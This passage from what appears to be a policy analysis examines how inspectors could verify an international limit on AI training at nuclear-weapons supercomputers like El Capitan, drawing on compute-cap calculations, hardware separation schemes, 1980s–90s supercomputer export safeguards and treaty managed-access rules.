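| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 33 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units, for a 12-meter container | 11 months |

Satellites are useful mainly at the top of this range. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, but nobody was trying to hide these facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider hiding one at the upper end difficult.

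Inspectors would know where to look at a known weapons laboratory, and satellite images could show a new hall, substation or row of cooling towers. But the existing supercomputer would mask smaller additions. El Capitan draws roughly 30 megawatts, so another 1,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 3 percent, which could look like a change in workload.

A laboratory could also increase its capacity without using more power by installing more efficient chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, but El Capitan uses about 0.7. Ten megawatts would therefore power 10,000 H100-equivalents at the first rate and more than 14,000 at the second. Each new generation of chips would make an old estimate of capacity less reliable, and an inspector outside the building could not see the upgrade.

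Barnett suggests that new chips should have to prove their location to work. This would help show that none had disappeared from a commercial data center, but a weapons laboratory would be unlikely to want chips on its classified network sending messages to an outsider.

National intelligence agencies could use informants or intercepted communications to look for what the other methods missed. Baker and colleagues note that states have long used intelligence to check agreements and can do so without the host's cooperation, but that its effectiveness is unclear and third parties find it hard to verify. If the United States accused China of exceeding its cap but refused to reveal its source, smaller countries would have to decide whether to believe it.

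Together, these checks would have a good chance of revealing a second El Capitan. They would be much less likely to reveal an extra 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the threshold for the draft treaty's ban in about a month. Outside checks are therefore better suited to a cap of tens of thousands of chips than to one of a hundred chips.

### How fast a fixed cap loses its meaning

Even an accurate count of chips would become less reassuring over time, because better training methods get more from the same hardware. Suppose negotiators set a cap that would let the exempt machines match, but not surpass, a 2026 frontier model after a year of training. If that model took 10^26 FLOP, the cap would be about 9,200 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of El Capitan. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year.

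With C_0 as the original cap and t as the number of years since the agreement began, the cap that gives the same protection is:

C_t = C_0 / 6^t

The table compares a cap that stays fixed with one that shrinks by this formula. The last column assumes that El Capitan's published rate of 3,000 standard weapons problems a day falls in proportion to its remaining chips.

| Years after the agreement | Time to match a 2026 frontier model under the fixed cap | Shrinking cap, H100-equivalents | Standard problems a day under the shrinking cap |
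|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 9,200 | 620 |
| 1 | 2 months | 1,530 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 days | 260 | 17 |
| 3 | 41 hours | 43 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 hours | 7 | 1 every two days |

Under the fixed cap, the exempt machines could perform the equivalent of six such training runs in the second year and 36 in the third. A state could use all of that computing to train a single model far beyond the 2026 frontier without changing the number of chips that inspectors count.

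The shrinking cap would prevent this but would soon end most weapons simulation on this kind of machine. Livermore would lose four-fifths of El Capitan at the start and more than 99 percent within two years. High-resolution problems would be affected most, falling from 170 a day to about one a day after two years and one a week after three, if they still fitted in the remaining memory. After about three and a half years, the exemption would be worthless to the host, because the cap would fall below 16 H100-equivalents, an amount the draft treaty would let anyone own without declaring it.

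The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold. The shrinking cap would take about nine years to reach 16 H100-equivalents at a twofold rate, and less than two years at a fiftyfold rate.

A state confined to a few thousand chips might also get less than the full sixfold gain each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefit of some training methods depends strongly on scale, so part of the measured improvement may come from growth in computing power.

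Negotiators could review the cap every year instead of fixing a schedule. But at each review, nuclear-weapon states would have to give up more of their simulation capacity because of advances in AI that inspectors might not be able to measure. A government that was certifying a warhead would have a strong reason to dispute any estimate of those advances. It could keep more of its weapons work under a given cap by moving its simulations to processors that are fast at physics and slow at AI training.

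## Separating secret simulation from inspectable computing

A nuclear-weapon state could close its weapons simulations to inspectors and do the rest of its large-scale computing where inspectors can examine it. It could divide the two by site, by section of one machine, by time or by type of hardware. Each division makes the closed part smaller or slower, but an inspector who confirms the division still learns nothing about what runs inside it. Separation can therefore enforce a training limit only if the closed part is too small, or too poorly suited to AI, to train a forbidden model.

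How small it must be depends on time as well as chips. Because a training run can stop and resume, an inspector has to add up all the hours for which each chip is closed. The closed part can't break the limit if:

closed chips × closed hours < training limit in FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × share of peak × 3,600)

One of El Capitan's chips, running at 35 percent of its peak speed, performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The table shows how much of the machine could be closed to inspection in a year under different limits.

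| Limit on one training run | Closed chip-hours allowed | Whole machine closed for | Or chips closed all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 810,000 | 18 hours | 92 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8.1 million | 7.6 days | 920 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 million | 76 days | 9,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 810 million | All year | All 44,544 |

El Capitan supplies about 390 million chip-hours a year. Under the draft treaty's ban on AI training at 10^24 FLOP, Livermore could keep only about 0.2 percent of them closed to inspectors.

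### Separate sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and Article V of the later draft treaty propose keeping AI chips apart from other computer hardware and off military installations. This would make inspection easier because, in a building that holds only AI chips, inspectors could follow every cable and question every undeclared box, and the host couldn't explain away a rack as unrelated secret equipment. A host would also have fewer reasons to refuse entry to a building outside a military base.

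A weapons supercomputer doesn't fit this scheme, because the same chips run the secret simulations and could train AI models. Livermore can't move El Capitan's AI chips to another building without moving the weapons computer too. Applied strictly, the rule would require the laboratory to give up the machine.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, however, already does its unclassified work on a separate machine, Tuolumne, which it rates as faster than its previous flagship, Sierra. Tuolumne has 4,608 chips, a tenth as many as El Capitan. At 35 percent of peak speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The laboratory's hardware page lists a lower 16-bit speed for Tuolumne and El Capitan than this estimate assumes. At the listed speed, Tuolumne would need 18 days, but Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured about twice that speed on a real chip.

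Inspectors would therefore have good reason to visit Tuolumne. In March 2025, its users could run a job on up to 256 nodes for 12 hours without special arrangements (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025, *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting*). At 35 percent of peak, a job of that size would perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows without approval.

An unclassified machine may still be off limits to foreigners. Tuolumne is inside Livermore, a weapons laboratory, so Chinese inspectors would need waivers to see it. Livermore also keeps rzAdams, a smaller machine with 512 of the same chips, in a restricted zone of its unclassified network. It could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 66 days. Moving both machines outside the laboratory would make visits simpler.

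Inspectors who cleared Tuolumne would know that nobody had used it for forbidden training, but they would learn nothing new about El Capitan, which is ten times its size and in the same data center. Because Livermore has Tuolumne, it couldn't argue that it had to run unclassified AI research on El Capitan. But the NNSA also wants to train models on classified data, and Tuolumne can't be used for that.

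### Switchable sections of one machine

Sandia National Laboratories built this kind of separation into two of its supercomputers. ASCI Red, which Intel installed in the late 1990s, was the first computer to exceed a trillion operations a second. Disconnect cabinets let operators break the network connections between a classified side and an unclassified one. Each side had its own disks, and the nodes that did the calculations had none, so secret files stayed on the classified side.

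Red Storm, which Cray and Sandia built as its successor, used the same idea on a larger scale. Its original 10,368 compute nodes formed a 27-by-16-by-24 grid in which each node connected to its neighbors. Sandia normally kept 2,688 nodes at one end classified and 2,688 at the other unclassified. Operators could attach the 4,992 nodes in the middle to either end. A cut across the grid broke only 384 connections, one for each position in a 16-by-24 layer.

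With a disconnect cabinet, an inspector could count the nodes on each side, confirm that the two sides were disconnected, and seal the cabinet so that nobody could reconnect them unnoticed. The inspector could then fully inspect the open section and would have a reliable maximum size for the closed one. Negotiators would need that maximum to set a cap on uninspected computing.

For a machine like El Capitan, the maximum would be far too high. If Livermore divided it in Red Storm's proportions, the permanently classified section would have about 11,500 chips and could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, or about one day with the switchable section attached. A closed section of 92 chips would stay below 10^24 FLOP for a year, but it would occupy only 23 of the machine's more than 11,000 nodes.

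El Capitan would also be harder to divide into two sections. Its network uses a dragonfly layout, in which nodes form groups and every group has links to the others. This shortens the path between any two nodes, but dividing the machine would break links from every group instead of a single layer. The machine has 720 storage modules close to the compute nodes, and Livermore would have to clear or remove any that had held weapons data before handing a section to inspectors.

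### Secret and open periods

Periods processing divides a computer's time between secret and non-secret work. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its glossary entry *periods processing* as handling information of different sensitivities at separate times and properly purging the system in between.

The Department of Energy's *Classified Information Systems Security Manual* (1999), which the department has since cancelled, required staff at a weapons laboratory to remove all information from the system before moving from one period to the next. An official had to approve the procedure, which could include clearing permanent storage, exchanging disks, and turning off the computer and everything attached to it. Each period also needed its own media, with separate copies of the operating system and all other software.

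These steps protect the host's secrets during the open period. But a thorough cleaning removes evidence of AI training along with the weapons data, so an inspector who arrives afterward can't tell from the machine whether the laboratory had been simulating a warhead or training a language model.

Because classified work requires separate media, the laboratory would remove its classified disks at the end of each secret period, lock them away, and bring them back for the next. Those disks could contain a partly trained model, so a laboratory could spread one forbidden run over many short secret periods. Limiting each period to 12 hours would achieve little unless the agreement also limited the yearly total. Under the draft treaty's ban, that yearly limit would be about 18 hours for El Capitan.

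Logs kept during the secret period might fill the gap, but the laboratory would treat them as classified too. The 1999 manual did not always require a computer to produce them. If several people shared a system that couldn't log automatically, the approving official only had to consider manual logging. A security officer could tolerate this because locked rooms and clearances already kept outsiders away from the data, but an inspector checking a training limit would have to worry about what the authorized users did.

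New weapons machines often have one long open period before they become secret. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes this period for El Capitan. The last computing hardware arrived in May 2024, administrators gained access in June, and the first users followed on an unclassified network. The laboratory formally accepted the machine in October. The report's chart of job sizes covers January 1 to March 16, 2025, the day before the planned move to the classified side. According to England and colleagues, no data on the machine's file system was to be preserved after the move.

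Such a period would be the easiest time for an inspector to count the chips and confirm their type and speed. The inspector could also record how known programs load the machine. During El Capitan's open phase, the laboratory and its vendors ran a neural-network benchmark and simulations of particle transport, fluid flow and the Earth's climate. Measurements of these programs might later help calibrate instruments used to examine secret work, but they would not show what the laboratory ran after March 17.

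Returning the machine to open work at regular intervals would be more difficult. El Capitan's move took months of preparation, although much of that time went into testing the system and adapting programs, not security procedures. Each time inspectors left, the host's security staff would also have to examine the hardware before weapons work resumed, because a visitor could have planted a device or altered software to record the next secret period.

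### Hardware that is poor at AI training

A state could instead keep the whole weapons computer closed and choose hardware poorly suited to training AI models. An inspector would check the processors when they arrived, and would not need to return if the processors couldn't train a forbidden model in a reasonable time and nobody could add others.

Secret simulations could run on ordinary processors without graphics chips, but the absence of those chips is weak evidence that a machine is harmless, as LineShine and Crossroads show. Crossroads, at Los Alamos, has 660,800 Intel processor cores and no accelerators. Its processors have units for multiplying matrices, however, and each core can perform 1,024 16-bit operations per clock tick. At 1.9 billion ticks a second, the machine has a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 1.3 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to 1,300 H100s. A training program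 that reached 35 percent of this peak, which may be optimistic, would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 26 days.

A stricter rule could forbid the low-precision arithmetic that makes AI training fast, since weapons codes have traditionally relied on 64-bit numbers. A chipmaker could permanently disable the low-precision functions at the factory. Chipmakers already turn off parts of a chip for other reasons. AMD, for example, disables two of every 40 compute units in El Capitan's chips so that it can sell chips with small manufacturing defects.

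The rule would slow training but not prevent it, because AI models can also train with 64-bit numbers. Livermore's hardware page lists a peak of 122.6 trillion operations a second for an El Capitan chip multiplying matrices of either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, an eighth of its 16-bit peak. At 35 percent of peak, the whole machine would take six days to reach 10^24 FLOP with 64-bit numbers, instead of 18 hours with 16-bit numbers. If the chipmaker also disabled the matrix units, the remaining 64-bit units would run at half the speed, and training would take 12 days.

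Those remaining units do the arithmetic that the weapons codes need, so a rule that disabled them would defeat the purpose of the machine. The speed at which a closed machine could safely run is easy to calculate:

10^24 FLOP / (31.6 million seconds × 0.35) ≈ 9 × 10^16 operations a second

A computer that could still run above about 90 petaflops under the precision rule could break the draft treaty's ban within a year. El Capitan's 64-bit peak is about 30 times that speed. The rule would be much more useful with a higher limit on training, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan about 20 months with its 64-bit matrix units, compared with 76 days at full speed.

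Inspectors would also have to trust that a disabled function stayed disabled. A software setting on the chip would offer little assurance, because the host controls the software. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. But these are meant for finding faults, Ansari writes, and the host can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. Existing weapons computers would have to run without these controls or shut down.

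### Limits on links between chips

Another hardware restriction that researchers have proposed for commercial data centers is slowing the connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. Chips could come in fixed groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Alternatively, an adjustable cap could limit how many chips connect or how much data passes between them.

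The aim is to let companies run AI models while preventing large-scale training. Copies of a model that answer users' questions don't need to communicate with one another, whereas copies that train together usually exchange results after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each node must exchange roughly 100 billion bytes a second to train a model with 671 billion parameters, and about a million to run it.

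A test of the idea used two nodes with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the nodes. Text generation sent about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation up to 700 kilobytes, so both stayed below a proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. A second test used DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains alone for long stretches and exchanges results only occasionally. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to detect. The tests were small, and the monitoring software ran on equipment that a cheating host could control.

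Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test physics simulations, the workloads that would cause problems for a weapons laboratory. The nodes in a large simulation must exchange data at every time step because the cells at the edge of each node's share depend on cells held by neighboring nodes. *Tools-CC-Bench (2026)* describes individual transfers of hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes in scientific computing.

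A simulation run on El Capitan gives a rough estimate of how much data nodes must exchange. LeGendre and Bertsch report that Ares, a Livermore fluid-flow code, ran a problem with 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 nodes, or about 48 million cells per node. If each node's cells formed a cube, the cube would be about 360 cells wide, with about 790,000 cells on its six faces. Sending ten 8-byte numbers for each of these face cells would take 63 megabytes per time step. El Capitan's links, at 100 gigabytes a second per node, could send that in less than a thousandth of a second. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take more than a minute, and a simulation of 100,000 steps would spend over two months just exchanging this data.

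A limit loose enough for a large simulation might also permit low-communication training. At one time step a second, the Ares problem would need 63 megabytes a second per node. DiLoCo in the two-node test would have averaged about 20, assuming it ran for as long as ordinary training. The comparison is crude because the test used a small model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* cites similar work at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed for large-scale training by a factor of about a hundred.

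Pods would also have to be small enough to limit training yet large enough for simulation. A pod could contain at most 92 of El Capitan's chips, or 23 nodes, without being able to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. The Ares problem used 89 times as many nodes. Small simulations would fit in a pod, but the laboratory could also split a training run among several pods and combine the results.

The weapons program is moving toward faster network links. Livermore's Lynx cluster, which will handle some classified work, has a network rated at 400 gigabits a second, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). Each of El Capitan's network ports carries 200 gigabits a second. Exchange Monitor quotes an NNSA official saying Lynx builds on the agency's own effort to develop next-generation supercomputer networks.

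### The cost to the weapons program

Using separate sites would be easiest, because Livermore already runs its open work on another machine. Making the closed machine safe to leave uninspected would be harder. LeGendre and Bertsch report that Ares achieved four times the throughput on El Capitan as on Sierra with half as many nodes, so each new node did about eight times as much work. Livermore would lose much of that gain if it moved to less capable hardware.

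Ordinary processors also use more electricity for the same work. On the TOP500 list, Crossroads scored 30 petaflops using 6.3 megawatts, and El Capitan debuted at 1,742 petaflops using 29.6 megawatts. A computer built like Crossroads would need about 360 megawatts to match El Capitan's score. Newer processors would need less power, but a machine that matched El Capitan at 64-bit arithmetic would also be fast enough to train a forbidden model.

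Changing processors also takes years of programming. Livermore began working with early hardware for El Capitan in 2020, five years before the machine entered production (Draeger, 2025, *El Capitan Update*). Programmers had to rethink how their codes used memory, and one software tool halved the memory that Livermore's Marbl code needed on the graphics chips. Designers would have to repeat some of this work for another type of processor and check that the results still agreed with old test data before relying on them to certify a warhead.

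The laboratories would also lose AI capabilities that they want for weapons work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) gives three reasons for needing such a large computer: better physics, finer three-dimensional detail, and large sets of simulations for measuring uncertainty and training AI. A restriction on low-precision arithmetic would slow the AI training and could slow some simulations too, because chipmakers now offer software that builds 64-bit results from many low-precision operations.

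Britain could accept these terms more easily than the United States because its Vulcan computer is already small enough to stay closed under the draft treaty's ban. For El Capitan, raising the training limit would help more than any rearrangement of the hardware, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP would leave Livermore's weapons designers with 23 nodes.

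## When exported supercomputers were watched for weapons work

If El Capitan is to keep running under a strict training limit, inspectors need some evidence of what it runs. The United States once tried to get such evidence about supercomputers it sold abroad. From the 1980s it attached safeguards to these machines, partly to prevent buyers from using them to design nuclear weapons. Buyers were allowed to do open science on them but not weapons simulation, which is the work El Capitan would be allowed to do.

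### The safeguards

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only countries that made supercomputers, reached a secret agreement on conditions for selling them. The main condition, described in the State Department's declassified papers *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), was that buyers deny access to anyone from the countries under CoCom restrictions. CoCom was the Western committee that limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc and China.

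Scientists from those countries had spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, which some officials thought was enough for significant military work. Officials broadly agreed that such scientists would be unlikely to attempt weapons work if they believed someone was monitoring them. The papers cite no case that tested this judgment.

Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, summarize the safeguards that later appeared in US export regulations. They applied to computers capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations a second, and the site had to:

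1. keep people from restricted countries physically away from the computer;
2. control strictly who received a password;
3. run only selected programs, under set conditions;
4. connect the computer to no network or remote terminal;
5. store usage logs securely and inspect them every day;
6. record how each program ran, monitor the use of the processor and of input and output, and look for attempts at unauthorized access.

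Goodman and colleagues call the first four "hard" controls, because they prevent misuse, and the last two "soft" controls, because they only detect it. Logs can show who ran which program and for how long, but Goodman and colleagues caution that logs can't identify the problem a program is solving. A program that calculates fluid flow, for instance, could be simulating an engine or part of a weapon.

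They also proposed posting Western systems managers at Russian sites to collect the logs, and later sending the logs out automatically by satellite. Russia would start with a small machine and receive more processors each year if it kept to the agreement. Co-author Ivan Sofronov headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the Russian weapons laboratory now known as Sarov.

Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the early safeguards were effective until the mid-to-late 1980s because supercomputers were large and few, and buyers needed prolonged support from the manufacturer. A buyer that broke the rules risked losing the support that kept its machine running. In 1985 there were 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, not counting the Defense Department's, and 44 of them were outside the United States.

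### Cray's application to sell to India

India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it faced the strictest terms. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced procedures under which the United States and Japan would consult each other before every supercomputer export to such a country. They would require strict safeguards and might refuse the sale.

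In 1990 the American manufacturer Cray applied for a license to sell India a supercomputer. According to Johnston, the review lasted until 1993, when the deal collapsed because India had developed its own supercomputer, which it then marketed in competition with Cray. A representative of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". Supporters of strict controls replied that the delay had postponed secret work on Indian nuclear weapons. Neither side could easily prove its point, since nobody outside India knew how Indian weapons designers would have used the Cray.

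When the United States lost a supercomputer sale, it had no influence over the computer used instead. By 1998 India was producing the Param series of computers, based on American microprocessors. US Energy Department officials believed a Param could perform about 2 billion operations a second but could not get access to one to test it, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress. An exported Cray would have come with passwords, approved programs and daily log checks.

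### The deliveries to Sarov and Snezhinsk

In January 1996 the US government relaxed its export rules to let companies sell computers capable of up to 7 billion operations a second to civilian buyers in Russia or China without a license. Sales to military or weapons buyers required a license starting at 2 billion operations a second. The exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it had, but GAO found that sometimes only the government had the information needed to tell. Commerce Department license approvals fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

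Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy wanted American computers to maintain its nuclear stockpile without explosive tests. The US government turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to supply them. In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had nevertheless obtained several machines from the American company Silicon Graphics. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk.

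Media reports put the computers' capability at about 4.5 billion operations a second, more than twice the limit for a weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had no license for the sale. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, said Russian officials had told the company that the machines were for environmental science, and admitted "serious judgmental errors". Johnston points out that the buyer's website described its work on nuclear explosives, and that a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed the buyer as a weapons design facility. The Justice Department was still investigating the company in January 1998.

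IBM computers also reached a Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law, one for each computer, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, identify the laboratory as Sarov but count 16 computers. The United States demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a new commercial computing center that opened in the same town in October 1999.

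American courts could punish IBM, but the US government couldn't make Russia return the computers. The Silicon Graphics sale became public because a minister was proud of it, not because an inspector found the machines. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the relaxed rules, told Congress that if the minister hadn't been proud, "we probably wouldn't know about these sales today".

### Checks that found the computer but not its use

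Congress responded in late 1997 with a law requiring the Commerce Department to visit every exported computer above 2 billion operations a second in about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan. American companies had sold 220 such machines to these countries between January 1996 and September 1997, 77 of them to China. Embassy officials had checked only 20 computers in the previous three years, and special teams from Washington had made 19 more visits in 1997. China allowed no checks until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

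A visit was useful for confirming that nobody had physically diverted the computer to another site, but it did not establish how the computer was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no specific training in computers. Experts could verify a computer's use by examining its internal data, but GAO described this as costly and intrusive.

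Export licenses could require the exporter or buyer to inspect logs and outputs, and could make the buyer accept short-notice inspections of its programs or remote electronic monitoring. The Commerce Department enforced little of this. Its officials said that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They held the exporter ultimately responsible for the safeguards, which left much of the checking to companies that wanted to sell to the same customers again.

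Later arrangements relied more on the buyer and its government. *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), describes a security plan that the buyer had to sign. If the buyer was a university or military organization in a country of concern, or the computer was especially powerful, the buyer's government usually had to certify the plan too. By then, the rules also covered remote users, whose sites might need their own signed plans.

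The checks did not keep pace with sales. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, including some of computers no longer powerful enough to need one. He also said Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with possible military uses, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. This was more than three years after China signed an agreement on such visits.

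One difficulty was that ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits. In 1991 a supercomputer was defined as any machine that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. By 1998 a personal computer with an Intel Pentium II chip could perform 408 million. The government raised the licensing threshold for Russia and China to 190 billion in 2002, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. *High Performance Computers*, a Commerce Department chapter on its 1998 controls, acknowledged that the controls were becoming less likely to achieve their aim but maintained that very large computers "remain controllable".

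Buyers could also upgrade a computer after the sale. Johnston cites reports from 1997 that China had bought machines just below the 2 billion limit and added processor boards to exceed it. When GAO asked, US agencies gave it no evidence that any country of concern had made such upgrades illegally, but with so few visits, illegal upgrades could easily have been missed.

### From exported computers to weapons laboratories

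These safeguards were designed for a host that had nothing to hide if it obeyed the rules. A monitor could read a weather program line by line and ask its programmers to explain it. A weapons laboratory has secrets even if it obeys a limit on AI training, and the thorough examination that GAO considered possible would expose them. An approved list of programs would also be less useful, because a host that declared its AI programs but left its weapons codes unnamed could run forbidden training and claim it was a weapons code.

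Logs are more promising, despite their sensitivity, because a training limit can be checked with less information than a ban on weapons work. An inspector enforcing a limit on FLOP mainly needs to know how many chips each job used and for how long, rather than what problem the program was solving. A job that used 1,000 of El Capitan's chips for a day, at 35 percent of their peak speed, would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Whatever it was computing, it could not reach 10^24 FLOP by itself, although 34 such jobs together could. If the logs also recorded which user ran which program, as the 1980s rules envisaged, the inspector could look for jobs that might be parts of the same training run.

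Goodman and colleagues wanted Western staff to collect the logs on machines that Western companies had built. A weapons laboratory, however, controls its own operating system and could omit a job from the logs or alter its recorded length, so an inspector would need independent evidence of how heavily the chips had been used.

Lists of users would reveal less than they did in the 1980s. Nationality was a rough guide to risk then, and a site could reduce the risk by turning away Soviet scientists. A government that broke a training limit on its own weapons computer would use its own cleared staff, who would already be on the list. The list might show that AI specialists had joined, but the American laboratories employ such people for permitted work. It would also contain the names of weapons designers, which a foreign intelligence service would value.

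Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven. But resident staff would have to be chosen differently. Goodman and colleagues wanted Western scientists to work beside Russian ones because the Western scientists would understand the programs. At Livermore, the host would especially want to keep out a foreign physicist who understood the programs. A better resident inspector would know how AI training looks from the outside but little about weapons physics, though the inspector's government could still pass any notes to its own weapons designers.

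As the seller, the United States had leverage because it could refuse a license, a spare part or the next upgrade, but nobody outside the country could do the same for an American-built machine like El Capitan. A supplier might still have some influence over a weapons laboratory that depends on foreign chips. But Ansari notes that current American controls on AI chip exports are based on the assumption that someone can verify a chip's use after its sale, and that they provide no way to do so.

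Inspection under an AI agreement would also have to be mutual, which was difficult even among allies in the 1980s. The United States asked Japan to bar Soviet-bloc scientists before it had a similar rule at home. According to the State Department papers, American negotiators had to promise action when asked about this, and officials feared that the partnership would suffer without it. Britain, France and Germany later refused to let American officials check computers on their territory, and carried out the checks themselves. The United States accepted this because it trusted those governments. Under a training limit, the host government's own compliance would be in doubt, so other countries would not trust its report.

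Inspectors may still have the early advantage of few machines to watch. The nuclear-weapon states probably have fewer large weapons computers today than the 44 American supercomputers that were abroad in 1985. A permanent team at each site would be affordable and, if the hosts let it in, could avoid the shortage of visits that weakened the checks of the 1990s.

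## Managed access to a classified computer building

Before a weapons laboratory admitted a permanent team of inspectors, both sides would have to agree on what the team could see. Several arms-control treaties already contain such rules, called managed access. Under the chemical treaty's version, the host may give inspectors less than full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they couldn't see has nothing to do with the suspected violation (Huang, 1998, *Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Livermore could easily restrict access, but it would have much more trouble showing that what it hid was irrelevant, because most of the evidence of what a computer has been doing is inside the computer.

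### The host's rights and duties

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member country. Part X of the convention's verification annex governs these visits. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol covers the IAEA's visits to look for undeclared nuclear work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area where a member suspects a nuclear explosion. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American analysis of the treaty, goes through the inspection rules paragraph by paragraph.

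| Treaty | What the host may do | What the host must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Part X | Remove sensitive papers; cover equipment and displays; log off computers and turn off data displays; limit sample tests to the presence or absence of listed chemicals; have inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms to see; in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Make every reasonable effort to show that anything hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation |
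| Additional Protocol, Article 7 | Restrict access to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security and information that could spread nuclear weapons | Let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity |
| Test-Ban Treaty | Cover equipment; limit radiation measurements; close sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 in total; make the final decision on access | Make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means |

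The treaties give examples of other proof. Under the chemical convention, a host can lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors can place instruments at the boundary of a closed site and look across its open ground. If they credibly show that they need to go inside, some of them may enter for specific tasks. A single closed site could enclose all of Livermore's main campus, which covers roughly 3 square kilometers.

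The Additional Protocol is the strictest for the host because it requires that managed access not prevent the IAEA from reaching its conclusion. The United States accepted that requirement, but with the national security exclusion that keeps the IAEA out of Livermore's weapons work altogether.

Under the test-ban rules, a host can also reject an inspector without giving a reason within 30 days of receiving the list of proposed inspectors, or later with 30 days' notice. It can't remove anyone from a team after learning of an inspection, and it must accept enough people for inspections to work. Livermore could use such a rule to turn away anyone trained in weapons physics.

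The test-ban treaty also bars citizens of the country that requested the inspection from joining the team. If an AI agreement copied that rule, an inspection requested by China would have no Chinese inspectors. Many inspectors would then probably come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised not to help those countries acquire them.

The chemical convention's list (Part X, paragraph 48) allows the host to log off its computers and turn off devices that display data. This would hinder inspectors far more at a computing center than at a chemical plant, where the main evidence is in the tanks, pipes and drains. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still find traces of a nerve agent by taking samples when all the control room screens are off.

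Inspectors at Livermore would have to look for evidence of training in the programs, data and job records, because training a model leaves no mark on a chip. If negotiators copied the paragraph unchanged, the host could follow the rules and still leave inspectors without that evidence.

The limit on sample tests is a more promising precedent because it lets inspectors learn whether a banned chemical is present without learning what else the plant makes. Sealed instruments that report only yes or no would do something similar for computing.

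The timetable of a challenge inspection would also be too slow for a supercomputer. According to Huang, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, and the two sides can then negotiate the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours. The host could therefore have five days before anyone went inside, enough time for El Capitan to complete six training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could watch the exits and search departing vehicles other than personal ones, but someone could still leave with a finished model on a drive in their pocket.

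### Practice inspections

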